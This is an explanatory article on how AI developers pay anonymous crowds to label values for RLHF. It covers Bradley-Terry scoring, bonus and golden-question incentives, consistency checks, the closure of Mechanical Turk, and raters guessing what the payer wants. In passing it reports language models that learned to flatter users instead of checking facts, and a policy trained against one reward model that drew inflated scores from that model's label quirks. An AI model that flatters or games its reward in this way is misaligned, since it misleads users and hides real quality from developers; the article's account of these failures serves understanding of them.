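# Paying anonymous crowds small sums to label values for AI training

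## How paid crowds came to label values for AI

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on people's opinions about which answers are good. A developer shows someone a model's two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and records the choice. Training on thousands of these choices shifts the model towards the kind of answer people picked. People paid to make these choices are raters, and whoever writes the task, the instructions and the payment rule is the payer. Some raters are professionals whom a firm has interviewed and contracted. Others belong to an open crowd. They sign up on a website or in an app and earn a few cents for each judgement, and the payer knows them only by an account number or a digital wallet.

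A value label is a judgement of what is better, acceptable or harmful. Two informed people can give opposite labels without either being mistaken, so the buyer has no answer key for telling careful work from careless work.

### From one comparison to a reward score

The usual way to train on value labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), who survey the method from a statistical perspective, call it a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences but note that it relies on noisy and subjective feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a detailed early account. Raters talked with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better reply,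 while those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model and picked the worse one. The researchers mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

A task of this form is a pairwise comparison. Nobody can ask a rater about every answer a model will ever write, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a request and an answer and gives a single number, the score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

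P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose a user writes that her elderly father insists on driving and asks what to do. Answer A suggests a talk and a driving assessment, and answer B tells her to take away the keys. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, which the formula converts to a 69 percent chance that the rater chooses A. If the rater chooses B, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that choice, which is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The penalty would have been 0.37 if the rater had chosen A. The training step then lowers A's score and raises B's, and these changes are more than twice as large as the opposite changes a vote for A would have caused. If five raters judge the pair and four choose A, the gap that best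 fits their votes is ln 4, about 1.39.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The score reflects whatever the raters' choices had in common, whether or not the developer wanted it. The university lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), from the course COSI-230B, points out that if raters tend to prefer longer or more polite answers, the reward model will score those answers higher. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge from December 2025, describes models that learned to tell users they had made an excellent point, which is easier than checking facts against reliable sources. Bai and colleagues measured a related effect by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training language models against one while scoring them with the other. The two reward models agreed well up to about 150,000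 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of one set of labels.

### Why only factual labels can be checked

People labelled data for AI before RLHF, and much of that work was about facts, such as whether a picture showed a cat or what a receipt said. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) separates this mostly objective work from the collection of human feedback, where raters judge which response is better or whether a text is harmful. A payer who doubts a factual label can look at the picture, and can test each rater by slipping in pictures whose contents are already known.

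Nothing comparable exists for the father and his car keys. The payer can compare a rater's choice with the payer's own opinion or with what most raters chose, but a mismatch may mean only that the rater disagrees. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority rates as safe but that still harm gay people. The wording and layout of the task also affect the labels. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment in which the share of labels marking offensive language ranged from 52 to 59 percent across five designs of the same labelling task.

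Many real comparisons mix the two kinds. If answer A also misstates the law on renewing a licence, that part can be checked, and a rater who prefers A may have missed the error. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty when collecting their data, partly because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might train it better.

### The parts of the arrangement

Buying value labels involves a task, a rater account, a payment rule, an aggregation rule that combines several raters' labels into one training signal, and the use of that signal in training. The first three are easiest to see on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known marketplace for this kind of work.

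On Mechanical Turk, the payer wrote a small self-contained task and set a price for it. Raters needed an account, which required giving Amazon a name, an email address and tax details and passing an identity check, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. So Amazon knew who its raters were, even where the payer did not. The payer had 30 days to approve or reject the work and could add a bonus for particularly good work. Amazon did not decide whether a rejection was fair. Krista Pawloski, who began rating there in 2008 and later became an organiser of the workers' group Turkopticon, writes in her In These Times article *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that payers could deny that a job had been done and refuse to pay, with no repercussions.

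Large labelling projects usually have about three raters per item, according to Eckman and colleagues, and the simplest way to combine their labels is to take the majority. The payer can instead train the reward model on every individual choice, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model then combines them. A four-to-one split produces the same fit whether everyone leans mildly towards A or four-fifths of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly oppose it.

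### Mechanical Turk from 2005 to 2026

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to label data on its own store, and opened it to outside customers in 2005. Tasks paid a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon reported more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries in its documentation. Most of the tasks Pawloski remembers were factual, such as adding keywords to photographs or finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labour. She also moderated videos, which was closer to value labelling. She cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study in which more than half of the platform's workers made less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

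Competitors such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor drew raters away from Mechanical Turk over the years, and doubts grew about how much of the work people still did without a language model. Amazon stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026. News of the closure broke on 25 August, and Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports that most raters she met heard it from one another. The marketplace closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), and AI developers could no longer hire its workforce through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services. Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond "an assessment".

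### The move to experts

By then laboratories were spending heavily on a different sort of rater. A magazine feature that appeared in Chinese on the news site 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains why. Models could improve at coding by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs, but no objective test exists for whether advertising copy or a financial analysis is good. AI companies therefore set out to create such tests, and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what counts as good work in their fields. One of them, a former content marketer called Katya in the feature, clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but found it suspicious and went no further. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply by message, and did. Before starting she had to sit an interview with an AI, sign a contract,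 accept a background check and install monitoring software.

Her employer was Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that sells training data to AI developers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of at least $133 each. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that in September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team while advertising for specialists.

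Written criteria turn part of the problem into checkable questions of fact, such as whether an answer mentions a driving assessment. But deciding whether it should mention one is still a value judgement, and a lawyer or a doctor has no special standing to say how much a father's independence should weigh against his safety. A broad crowd may be a better source of such judgements than a small panel of experts, if the payer can get honest answers from it.

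### What remains of the open crowd, and how it gets paid

Some of the crowd has moved to research panels. Prolific, a British platform, supplies participants for surveys and AI work, though experts now make up 30 percent of them, according to PYMNTS. Others do the work inside phone apps. The start-up Rapidata lets users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush answer a short rating task instead of watching an advertisement. Its founder, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that 50 to 60 percent of users take the task. The company says it can reach 15 to 20 million people and collect 1.5 million judgements an hour. It tracks each user through an anonymised ID and does not collect personal identities. Users get to skip the advertisement whether they consider their answer or tap quickly.

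Other firms pay in cryptocurrency, either bitcoin or a token, which is a unit of value that a company or project issues on a blockchain. Paul Itoi, the founder of the labelling company Stakwork, explained how he started paying in bitcoin in an interview from about 2022, Rooke's *Paul Itoi on Stakwork, Sphinx Chat, Earning Bitcoin, and AI vs. Humans*. He had been paying people in Argentina over $20 an hour through PayPal to type in nutrition labels, but they kept quitting out of boredom. So he split the job into single lines and paid one or two cents a line over the Lightning Network, a system built on Bitcoin that handles small payments without recording each one in Bitcoin's public ledger. Itoi said some competitors were looking at Solana, another blockchain, for the same purpose.

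Mechanical Turk could also price a task at a cent, but only because it held earnings in a balance and paid them out every 3 to 30 days. New raters waited at least 10 days for their first transfer. Raters were paid by transfer to a US bank account or by Amazon gift card, and many outside the United States could only get the gift card. Itoi said a new Stakwork rater could receive bitcoin 60 to 90 seconds after signing up, without giving an email address, a phone number or a Social Security number, which opens the work to anyone with a phone and an internet connection.

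Anonymous payment also hides most of what a payer could have known about the rater. Eckman and colleagues note that crowd raters tend to be younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and that when these traits correlate with the labels people give, a different crowd produces a different model. A payer who sees only wallets cannot correct for this or easily tell whether ten wallets belong to ten people. Stakwork's experience shows that the payments go through, but its tasks were mostly factual, such as drawing boxes around stop signs, so it is weak evidence about paying for opinions.

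### An example in numbers

Suppose a developer wants value labels for 10,000 pairs of answers, including the pair about the father's car keys. That is a realistic size for a small project. *Preference Data on a Budget* (2026), an engineer's guide on tianpan.co, suggests 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs as a viable start. Five raters judge each pair at 5 cents a judgement, so the 50,000 judgements cost $2,500. The raters are pseudonymous, meaning each has a lasting account or wallet with no legal name attached.

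It takes 60 seconds to read a request and two answers carefully, so a careful rater makes $3 an hour, less than half the US minimum wage. A rater who clicks at random takes 3 seconds and makes $60 an hour, more than Katya's advertised rate. To pay careful raters $45 an hour, the developer would have to pay 75 cents a judgement, or $37,500 in all.

If careful raters would prefer answer A 80 percent of the time, but 40 percent of raters click at random, A's expected share of the votes falls from 80 percent to 68, and the score gap that fits those votes falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The developer sees only a closer vote, which an attentive but more divided crowd could also have produced.

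## Paying for effort: bonuses, test questions and monitoring

The developer in the last example pays 5 cents for a judgement whether the rater reads both answers or clicks at random, and cannot tell which of the two happened. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the payer) sets the terms of payment, and the agent (the rater) then decides how hard to work, which the principal cannot observe. The standard model assumes that the rater picks the level of effort with the highest value of

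expected pay − cost of the effort

Careful rating is tedious and takes time the rater could spend earning money elsewhere. Flat pay doesn't depend on effort, so a rater who cares only about money does best by clicking through without thinking. To reward care, the payer has to tie some of the pay to something that careful raters achieve more often than careless ones. The payer can test raters on a few comparisons whose answers hardly anyone disputes, or show them the same comparison twice and see whether they repeat their choice. The payer can also compare raters with one another, but this creates other problems.

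### A bonus for passing a test

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply the principal-agent model to pairwise comparisons. They describe a rater's effort with a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1. In the simpler of their two versions, θ is the share of comparisons that the rater reads carefully, and on the rest the rater flips a coin. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

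θp + (1 − θ)/2

With p at 0.8 and θ at 0.6, that comes to 68 percent, the same as for the mixed crowd in the last example. In the other version, low effort shrinks the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a gap of 0.8, a fully careful rater has a 69 percent chance of picking answer A, but a rater whose θ is 0.5 has only a 60 percent chance.

The payer estimates θ, the share of questions a rater reads rather than guesses, by mixing in golden questions, to which the payer already has accepted answers. The payer first announces a base payment and a bonus for passing the test, and the rater then chooses θ. Afterwards the payer finds the θ that makes the rater's answers to n golden questions most probable, and pays the bonus if that estimate reaches the pass mark. Suppose careful raters get 95 percent of golden questions right and guesses are right half the time. A rater who gets eight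 out of ten right has an estimated θ of 0.67, because reading two-thirds of the questions and guessing the rest gives 80 percent correct answers on average.

How large does the bonus need to be? Suppose the developer hands out the work in batches of 40 comparisons, four of them golden questions, and pays a bonus to raters who get all four right. The base pay for a batch is $2.00. A random clicker has an even chance on each golden question and passes 1 time in 16. A careful rater passes about 81 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself four times). Careful work takes 40 minutes instead of 2. If the rater could earn $3 an hour elsewhere, the extra 38 minutes cost $1.90. Careful work raises the chance of the bonus by 75 percentage points, so it pays only if

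0.75 × bonus > $1.90, or bonus > $2.53

The bonus has to be larger than the base pay to give a purely self-interested rater a reason to read. A bonus of 20 cents would add to the cost without doing so. With the larger bonus, a careful rater earns $4.06 a batch on average, or about $6.10 an hour. The developer's 50,000 judgements then cost about $5,640 instead of $2,500, partly because a tenth of the answers are now to test questions.

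This calculation assumes that a clicker spends the 38 spare minutes on something that pays $3 an hour. If clickers can do more batches instead, no bonus is large enough. Each extra dollar of bonus is worth 81 cents per 40 minutes to a careful rater and $1.25 to a clicker, who finishes 20 batches in that time. The developer therefore has to limit how many batches each rater can take, which works only if people cannot open several accounts.

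### Why raters aim just above the pass mark

When a rater must answer all four golden questions correctly, reading only some of the comparisons is a poor choice. Reading half of them saves half the time but cuts the chance of passing to 28 percent. A longer test that allows some errors makes it worthwhile to skip a few comparisons. Suppose ten of the 40 comparisons are golden questions and eight right answers earn the $2.53 bonus. A rater who reads everything passes 99 percent of the time. The most profitable choice under this contract is to read 89 percent of the comparisons, which lowers the chance of passing to 93 percent. The rater gives up 14 cents of expected bonus but saves 20 cents' worth of time.

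Now suppose the developer tests over ten batches at once, with 100 golden questions, a pass mark of 80 and a bonus ten times as large. The test is more precise, so the rater can work closer to the pass mark without much risk. The rater now profits most by reading 81 percent of the comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, in general, a strategic rater's effort approaches the pass mark as the number of golden questions grows. A payer who wants a particular level of effort has to set the mark just below it.

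This wastes much of the benefit of a longer test. If the rater had gone on reading 89 percent of the comparisons, the longer test would have cut the chance of failing from 6.6 percent to about 0.06 percent. Because the rater eases off, it falls only to about 2.2 percent. In ordinary statistical testing, where the thing under test does not react, the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with n. With a strategic rater, Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the variance of the result, which is close to the chance of failing when most raters pass, falls only in proportion to

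1/√(n log n)

By that formula, a payer with 100 golden questions would need about 5,400 to cut the failure rate to a tenth of its current level. The rate falls slowly because the rater's safety margin shrinks like √(log n / n), almost as fast as the random error in the payer's estimate, which shrinks like 1/√n. Some raters who worked exactly as hard as the payer wanted will fail no matter how long the test is.

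These failures cost the payer money because most people want higher pay when their wages depend partly on luck. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, shows that the randomness would cost the payer nothing if raters did not mind risk. For raters who do mind, it finds that a linear contract, which pays for each test question separately, is better than a single bonus. The payer's loss from not seeing effort then falls in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract improves on that rate. In the example with four golden questions, the developer could drop the base pay and offer $1.06 for each one answered correctly. Careful raters would earn $4.03 a batch on average and clickers $2.12, close to what they earn with the bonus, but a single slip would cost a careful rater $1.06 instead of $2.53. However, linear pay gives the payer less exact control over raters'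 effort, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues.

### Choosing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that a golden question needs a nearly certain answer and has to look like the other tasks.

The comparison about the father and his car keys fails the first requirement. If all four golden questions were like it, and careful raters chose answer A 80 percent of the time, a careful rater would pass only 41 percent of the time and the bonus would have to exceed $5.47. Many of the people who lost the bonus would lose it only because they held the minority opinion. The second requirement matters because raters who can spot the golden questions can earn the bonus by reading only those.

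To find suitable questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues have an existing reward model predict the choice in each comparison. They keep the comparisons whose predicted probability is furthest from 50 percent, which people can then check. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90 percent of the time for the most certain tenth of comparisons. A payer who writes the accepted answers personally may instead end up testing whether workers share the payer's opinions.

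The two requirements tend to conflict, because a question with a nearly certain answer is often easy to answer at a glance. Suppose a rater skims each comparison in 10 seconds and still gets 90 percent of the golden questions right. This rater would pass 66 percent of the time, and the bonus would have to exceed $10.50 for careful reading to pay better. Yet skimming may be useless on the contested comparisons, which the developer most wants people to think about.

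Liu, Cai and colleagues tried out their method on Prolific with 90 raters. Each rater judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons, two of them golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. For 45 raters the golden questions were disguised, with nothing to set them apart from the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven remaining comparisons:

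| Golden questions | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better than instructed ones did, with a gap of 11 points rather than 7. The sample was small, and the difference amounts to less than a third of one comparison per rater. It may also have little to do with attention, because the disguised questions tested judgements about safety, as the other seven comparisons did, while the instructed ones tested only whether the rater had read the instruction. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show that bonuses made anyone more careful. The seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so it is unclear how well golden questions predict careful work on contested ones.

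Some payers let raters see that they are being tested and give them feedback. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that, for tasks such as marking objects in pictures, testing raters both before and during the work kept quality higher than doing only one of these. Warnings and bonuses linked to the results improved quality further. But golden questions take effort to prepare, so payers have a limited stock. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that groups of raters can exploit this by pooling what they know to identify the golden questions.

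### Asking the same question twice

A payer could instead have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how many labels the expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful only some of the time. The number was between 100 and 500 per rater on three of the four preference datasets they examined, because most comparisons were so close that careful people often disagree on them. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford this much checking could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

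They propose a self-consistency check instead. The payer shows a rater some comparisons twice, some distance apart, and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. If θ is again the share of comparisons that the rater reads carefully, the chance of a match is

1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

Here δ/2 (δ is delta) is the probability that a careful rater changes their mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats a choice 95 percent of the time and a random clicker 50 percent of the time. These are the same rates as for the golden questions above, so four repeated comparisons would require the same $2.53 bonus.

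This check does not need an accepted answer, so the payer can use it on contested questions, where golden questions are no help. Someone can pass by saying twice that the daughter should take away her father's keys, or by preferring the driving assessment twice. In the group's calculations, the check usually needs fewer labels than an expert does to reach the same reliability, and the difference is largest on datasets with many close calls. That result depends on the values they assumed for δ, though, and careful people may change their minds more often on close calls.

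A bigger weakness is the assumption that careless raters answer at random. Someone who always picks the first answer, or the longer one, is consistent without reading either. The payer can catch the first habit by swapping the order of the answers the second time, but this doesn't reveal a preference for length. That preference also does more harm than random clicking, because the reward model learns it. Golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better would catch it, so the two checks work better together than alone.

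### When the rater has an AI suggestion to lean on

Labelling platforms often show raters a model's suggested label and ask them to confirm or correct it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study how this affects accuracy bonuses. Checking a suggestion makes a difference only when the suggestion is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the reward for checking shrinks as the AI improves. When the payer offers a fixed sum for each correct answer, the payment needed to keep raters checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Yin, Su and Li prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for ordinary golden questions, can stop this growth, although the best rules can slow it.

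If the suggestions in the running example are right on 95 percent of the golden questions, a rater who accepts every suggestion finishes in two minutes and passes 81 percent of the time. Someone who reads everything passes just as often, so no bonus, however large, makes reading worthwhile.

Their remedy is to show a deliberately wrong suggestion in a random share of tasks and pay a bonus to raters who correct it. In the simplest version of their model, a rater's effort equals that share multiplied by the bonus and no longer depends on the AI's accuracy. They tested the method on data from a post-election survey, using simulated raters who behaved as the model assumes. The method needed about 80 percent less money to produce equally precise estimates. Whether real raters would respond as well is unknown, and the payer still needs tasks with known answers.

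The payer must also control the suggestions that raters use. If a rater consults a chatbot in another window, offering the rater more money does not improve the chatbot's answer. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers promised 23 language models 50 cents for each correct answer. Average accuracy stayed between 68 and 69 percent with or without the promise.

### What happened when payers offered more

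In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when the pay was higher but did not do them any better. Those who earned more also came to think their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than those who earned less. Later experiments with bonuses gave conflicting results.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explain much of the conflict with a series of randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 people proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling errors, for a base pay of 50 cents. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75 percent of the errors that others found. They caught 1.3 more errors on average than people without a bonus, as did people who received the extra dollar unconditionally. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay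 averaging $0.97 a person instead of $1.50.

In the simple principal-agent model, an unconditional dollar should not change anyone's effort. Ho and colleagues think it did because raters on Mechanical Turk feared having their work rejected, and had more to lose when the pay was higher. To test this, they promised some people their pay for finding just one error. Where there was no bonus, people with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than people without it. Ho and colleagues therefore write the rater's expected payoff as

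base × P(base) + bonus × P(bonus) − cost

where the two probabilities are the rater's own guesses and rise with the quality of the work. If a platform pays a wallet within seconds of each judgement and cannot take the money back, the first probability is close to 1 however poor the work is. Such a platform probably gives up some effort that Mechanical Turk got from the fear of rejection alone.

The size of the bonus mattered. A bonus of 5 cents did little, while each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more errors found. Ho and colleagues note that an earlier experiment that found almost no effect had offered a bonus of only 3 cents on top of 30. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent and found that size by itself changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues suggest that even 4 cents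 may have been enough to get people's full effort. In the same experiment, people who did two tasks in a row worked better on the second if the bonus had gone up and worse if it had gone down. A payer who starts high and then cuts the rate may therefore get less careful work than one who paid the lower rate all along.

Ho and colleagues also varied the pass mark. Asking people to find 25 or 75 percent of the errors that others found improved the work. Asking for all of them made no clear difference, perhaps because some people gave up. People who had to find five errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25 percent, although 25 percent of 20 errors is also five. This fits the idea that raters aim for a mark when they know exactly what it is, though the people who had to find five did not stop reading any earlier.

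Bonuses did not clearly help people copy out handwriting or transcribe recordings of speakers with heavy accents. People who spent longer on these two tasks were no more accurate, whereas in the proofreading task each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only where extra effort improves the results. They advise running a small trial first and plotting time spent against quality.

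Someone paying for value labels has no measure of their quality. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* makes a similar distinction, reporting that several studies have found that higher pay improves work whose accuracy the payer can check. A worker who spends extra minutes on the father's case might reach a better-considered opinion or the same opinion more slowly, and the payer couldn't tell which from the label.

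Payers rarely work out what a bonus needs to achieve. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 crowd studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 offered both base pay and a bonus. Most researchers did not explain how they had chosen the amounts.

### Whether payment can crowd out care

The principal-agent model leaves out people who would have done careful work anyway. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that payment can weaken these people's motivation. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for it, and after the rewards stopped, they drew less in their free time than the others. Their drawings were also slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on labelling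 platforms, where payers raise rewards and tighten controls as raters lose interest, and raters respond by looking for the fastest way to meet the requirements.

The children had been drawing for fun, but most people on Mechanical Turk came for the money and had less interest in the task to lose. An experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, which Ho and colleagues describe, gives better evidence for the effect of small payments. College students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A very small bonus for correct answers made them do worse than no bonus, and a large one made them do better. The 5-cent bonus in the proofreading experiment had little effect.

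None of these experiments involved value labels, which may be more vulnerable than proofreading. Someone who has cared for an elderly parent might think hard about the father and his keys without being paid. If the same question is one of 40 in a batch with hidden tests, that person has reason to wonder which answer the payer wants.

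## When pay rewards agreement with the payer

A rater who suspects that any question may be a hidden test has to work out both which answer is better and which one the payer has marked as correct. On a factual question, a rater who sees a cat in a picture expects the payer to have seen one too, so a bonus for matching the payer's answer rewards careful looking and honest reporting. With value labels, the answer the rater thinks is better may differ from the payer's, and the bonus then goes to whoever guesses the payer's opinion.

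### What a self-interested rater reports

Suppose the payer offers a base payment w for a judgement and a bonus b if the label matches the payer's own answer. Let p be the probability, in the rater's mind, that the payer's answer is A. The rater expects to earn

w + p × b for reporting A

w + (1 − p) × b for reporting B

Reporting A pays more whenever p is above one half. The rater's own opinion of the two answers appears in neither line.

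In the example of the daughter who asks about her father's driving, suppose a rater prefers A, the talk and the driving assessment. Because the instructions stress avoiding harm, the rater thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the payer has marked B, taking away the keys, as correct. If the base payment and the bonus for matching the payer are 5 cents each, an honest label earns 6 cents on average and a label for B earns 9. A rater who dislikes misreporting may well accept the 3-cent loss.

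The loss is much bigger under the batch contract from the last section, which pays a $2.53 bonus for getting all four golden questions right. If one of the four is the father's case and the other three have undisputed answers, a careful rater passes 69 percent of the time by reporting B on the father's case and 17 percent of the time by reporting A. A rater who honestly prefers A therefore loses $1.30 on average by saying so. Raters can't tell which 4 of the 40 comparisons are golden, so the same incentive applies to every contested comparison in the batch. If each has a one in ten chance of being golden, an honest minority opinion costs the rater about 13 cents on average, compared with base pay of 5 cents per judgement.

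Raters who report what they think the payer wants damage the data more than lazy raters do. Random clicking narrowed A's lead, but A still won. If half of the people who prefer A report B instead, A's share falls from 80 to 40 percent. The score gap that fits the votes then falls from 1.39 to −0.41, and the reward model scores B higher. Checks for laziness miss these raters because they read both answers, get the factual tests right and give the same answer when they see a comparison twice. They may also be wrong about what the payer wants, and then the labels record neither the raters' opinions nor the payer's.

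### Test questions that a reward model is sure about

A payer can try to keep contested questions out of the test by using the comparisons a reward model is most certain about, as Liu, Cai and colleagues do. This probably removes many contested items, since the model's predictions for these comparisons usually matched the recorded labels. But a match shows only that the model can predict the usual answer. If a question splits raters four to one and the dataset records the majority's choice, a model that predicts that choice will match the label every time.

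Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. More than three quarters of these disagreements were about things such as how long or technical an answer should be, or what an unclear request meant. Zhang and colleagues also tested the reward model that Liu, Cai and colleagues had used. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a probability of 84 percent where raters agreed, and still 76 percent where most raters had called the pair a tie. Raters presumably agree more often on the comparisons where the model's certainty is highest than these averages suggest, but a model's certainty is only a rough guide to whether people agree.

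People whose views differ from the model's may fail golden questions even when most people find the answers obvious. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics. Suppose most careful raters agree with the model on 95 percent of the golden questions, but careful raters from one group agree on only 70 percent. If raters must match the model on all four questions they are given, 81 percent of the majority pass, compared with 24 percent of the group. If the payer drops everyone who fails, a group that made up a tenth of the raters shrinks to about 3 percent of those who remain.

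Asking people to review the chosen questions helps only if the reviewers know how others would answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, gives an example where they might not. People who live in a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depictions representative. A team of outsiders could agree on an answer that seems obvious to them and then fail locals who answer differently.

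### Approval, rejection and the rater's record

On Mechanical Turk, a payer could reject work after seeing it, and so could make the whole payment depend on agreement. If the rater in the father's case expected the payer to reject every label that differed from the payer's own, an honest label would earn 1 cent on average and a label for B would earn 4 cents.

Pay can push raters towards agreeing with the payer even if the payer has no policy of rewarding agreement, because raters act on what they expect. In *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock describe an invented but typical worker, Dana, who spends nearly half an hour on a survey about political beliefs that was supposed to take ten minutes and pay $1. The researcher rejects the work without explanation and never answers Dana's message, both of which the platform allows. Someone in Dana's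 position cannot tell whether the researcher found a technical fault, suspected carelessness or disliked the answers.

A rejection also stays on the rater's record, which payers use to decide who may take their tasks. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), researchers recruited people to compare chatbot answers and admitted only Prolific members with an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Applicants also had to score above 80 percent on ten questions based on the researchers' guidelines. If a rater exactly at the 99 percent threshold has a 5-cent judgement rejected, they need 99 approvals to qualify again, which takes more than an hour and a half at a minute per task. The risk of losing future work can therefore outweigh the payment for the label.

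Some evidence suggests that raters respond to these pressures. In research on raters in poorer countries, Munir and colleagues find that raters set aside their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid. They call this "performative alignment." It is unclear how many labels this changes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that some crowd workers said they might avoid studies that run over several sessions, because a rejection could damage their record. If raters avoid contested tasks for the same reason, the payer never gets their opinions on those tasks.

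The more a rater needs the money, the less they can risk losing it by disagreeing with the payer. In a survey of 160 US data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Most of them worked through contractors rather than in an open crowd, but crowd workers who depend on 5-cent judgements to pay the rent are probably no freer to disagree.

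Instant payment in bitcoin removes part of this pressure because the payer cannot punish an unwelcome opinion by withholding the money.

### Screening raters by agreement with staff

A payer can also select for agreement before paid work starts, as AI developers have done since the early days of RLHF. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. They noted that the comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that low agreement made it harder for Scale AI to control quality.

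OpenAI's next project asked raters to compare summaries of texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 percent on the easiest. It reached about 95 percent where they had discussed the comparisons, so high agreement can come from discussion as well as from care. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement rates did not help.

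OpenAI chose contractors for its InstructGPT models partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers selected about 40 people through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates marked sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff on both tasks. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive requests and asked which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, then used their own judgement to make the final choice.

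The 75 percent was an entry standard. Once at work, the chosen raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group that OpenAI hired without screening agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening did not obviously lead to more agreement, though the two groups may have judged different comparisons.

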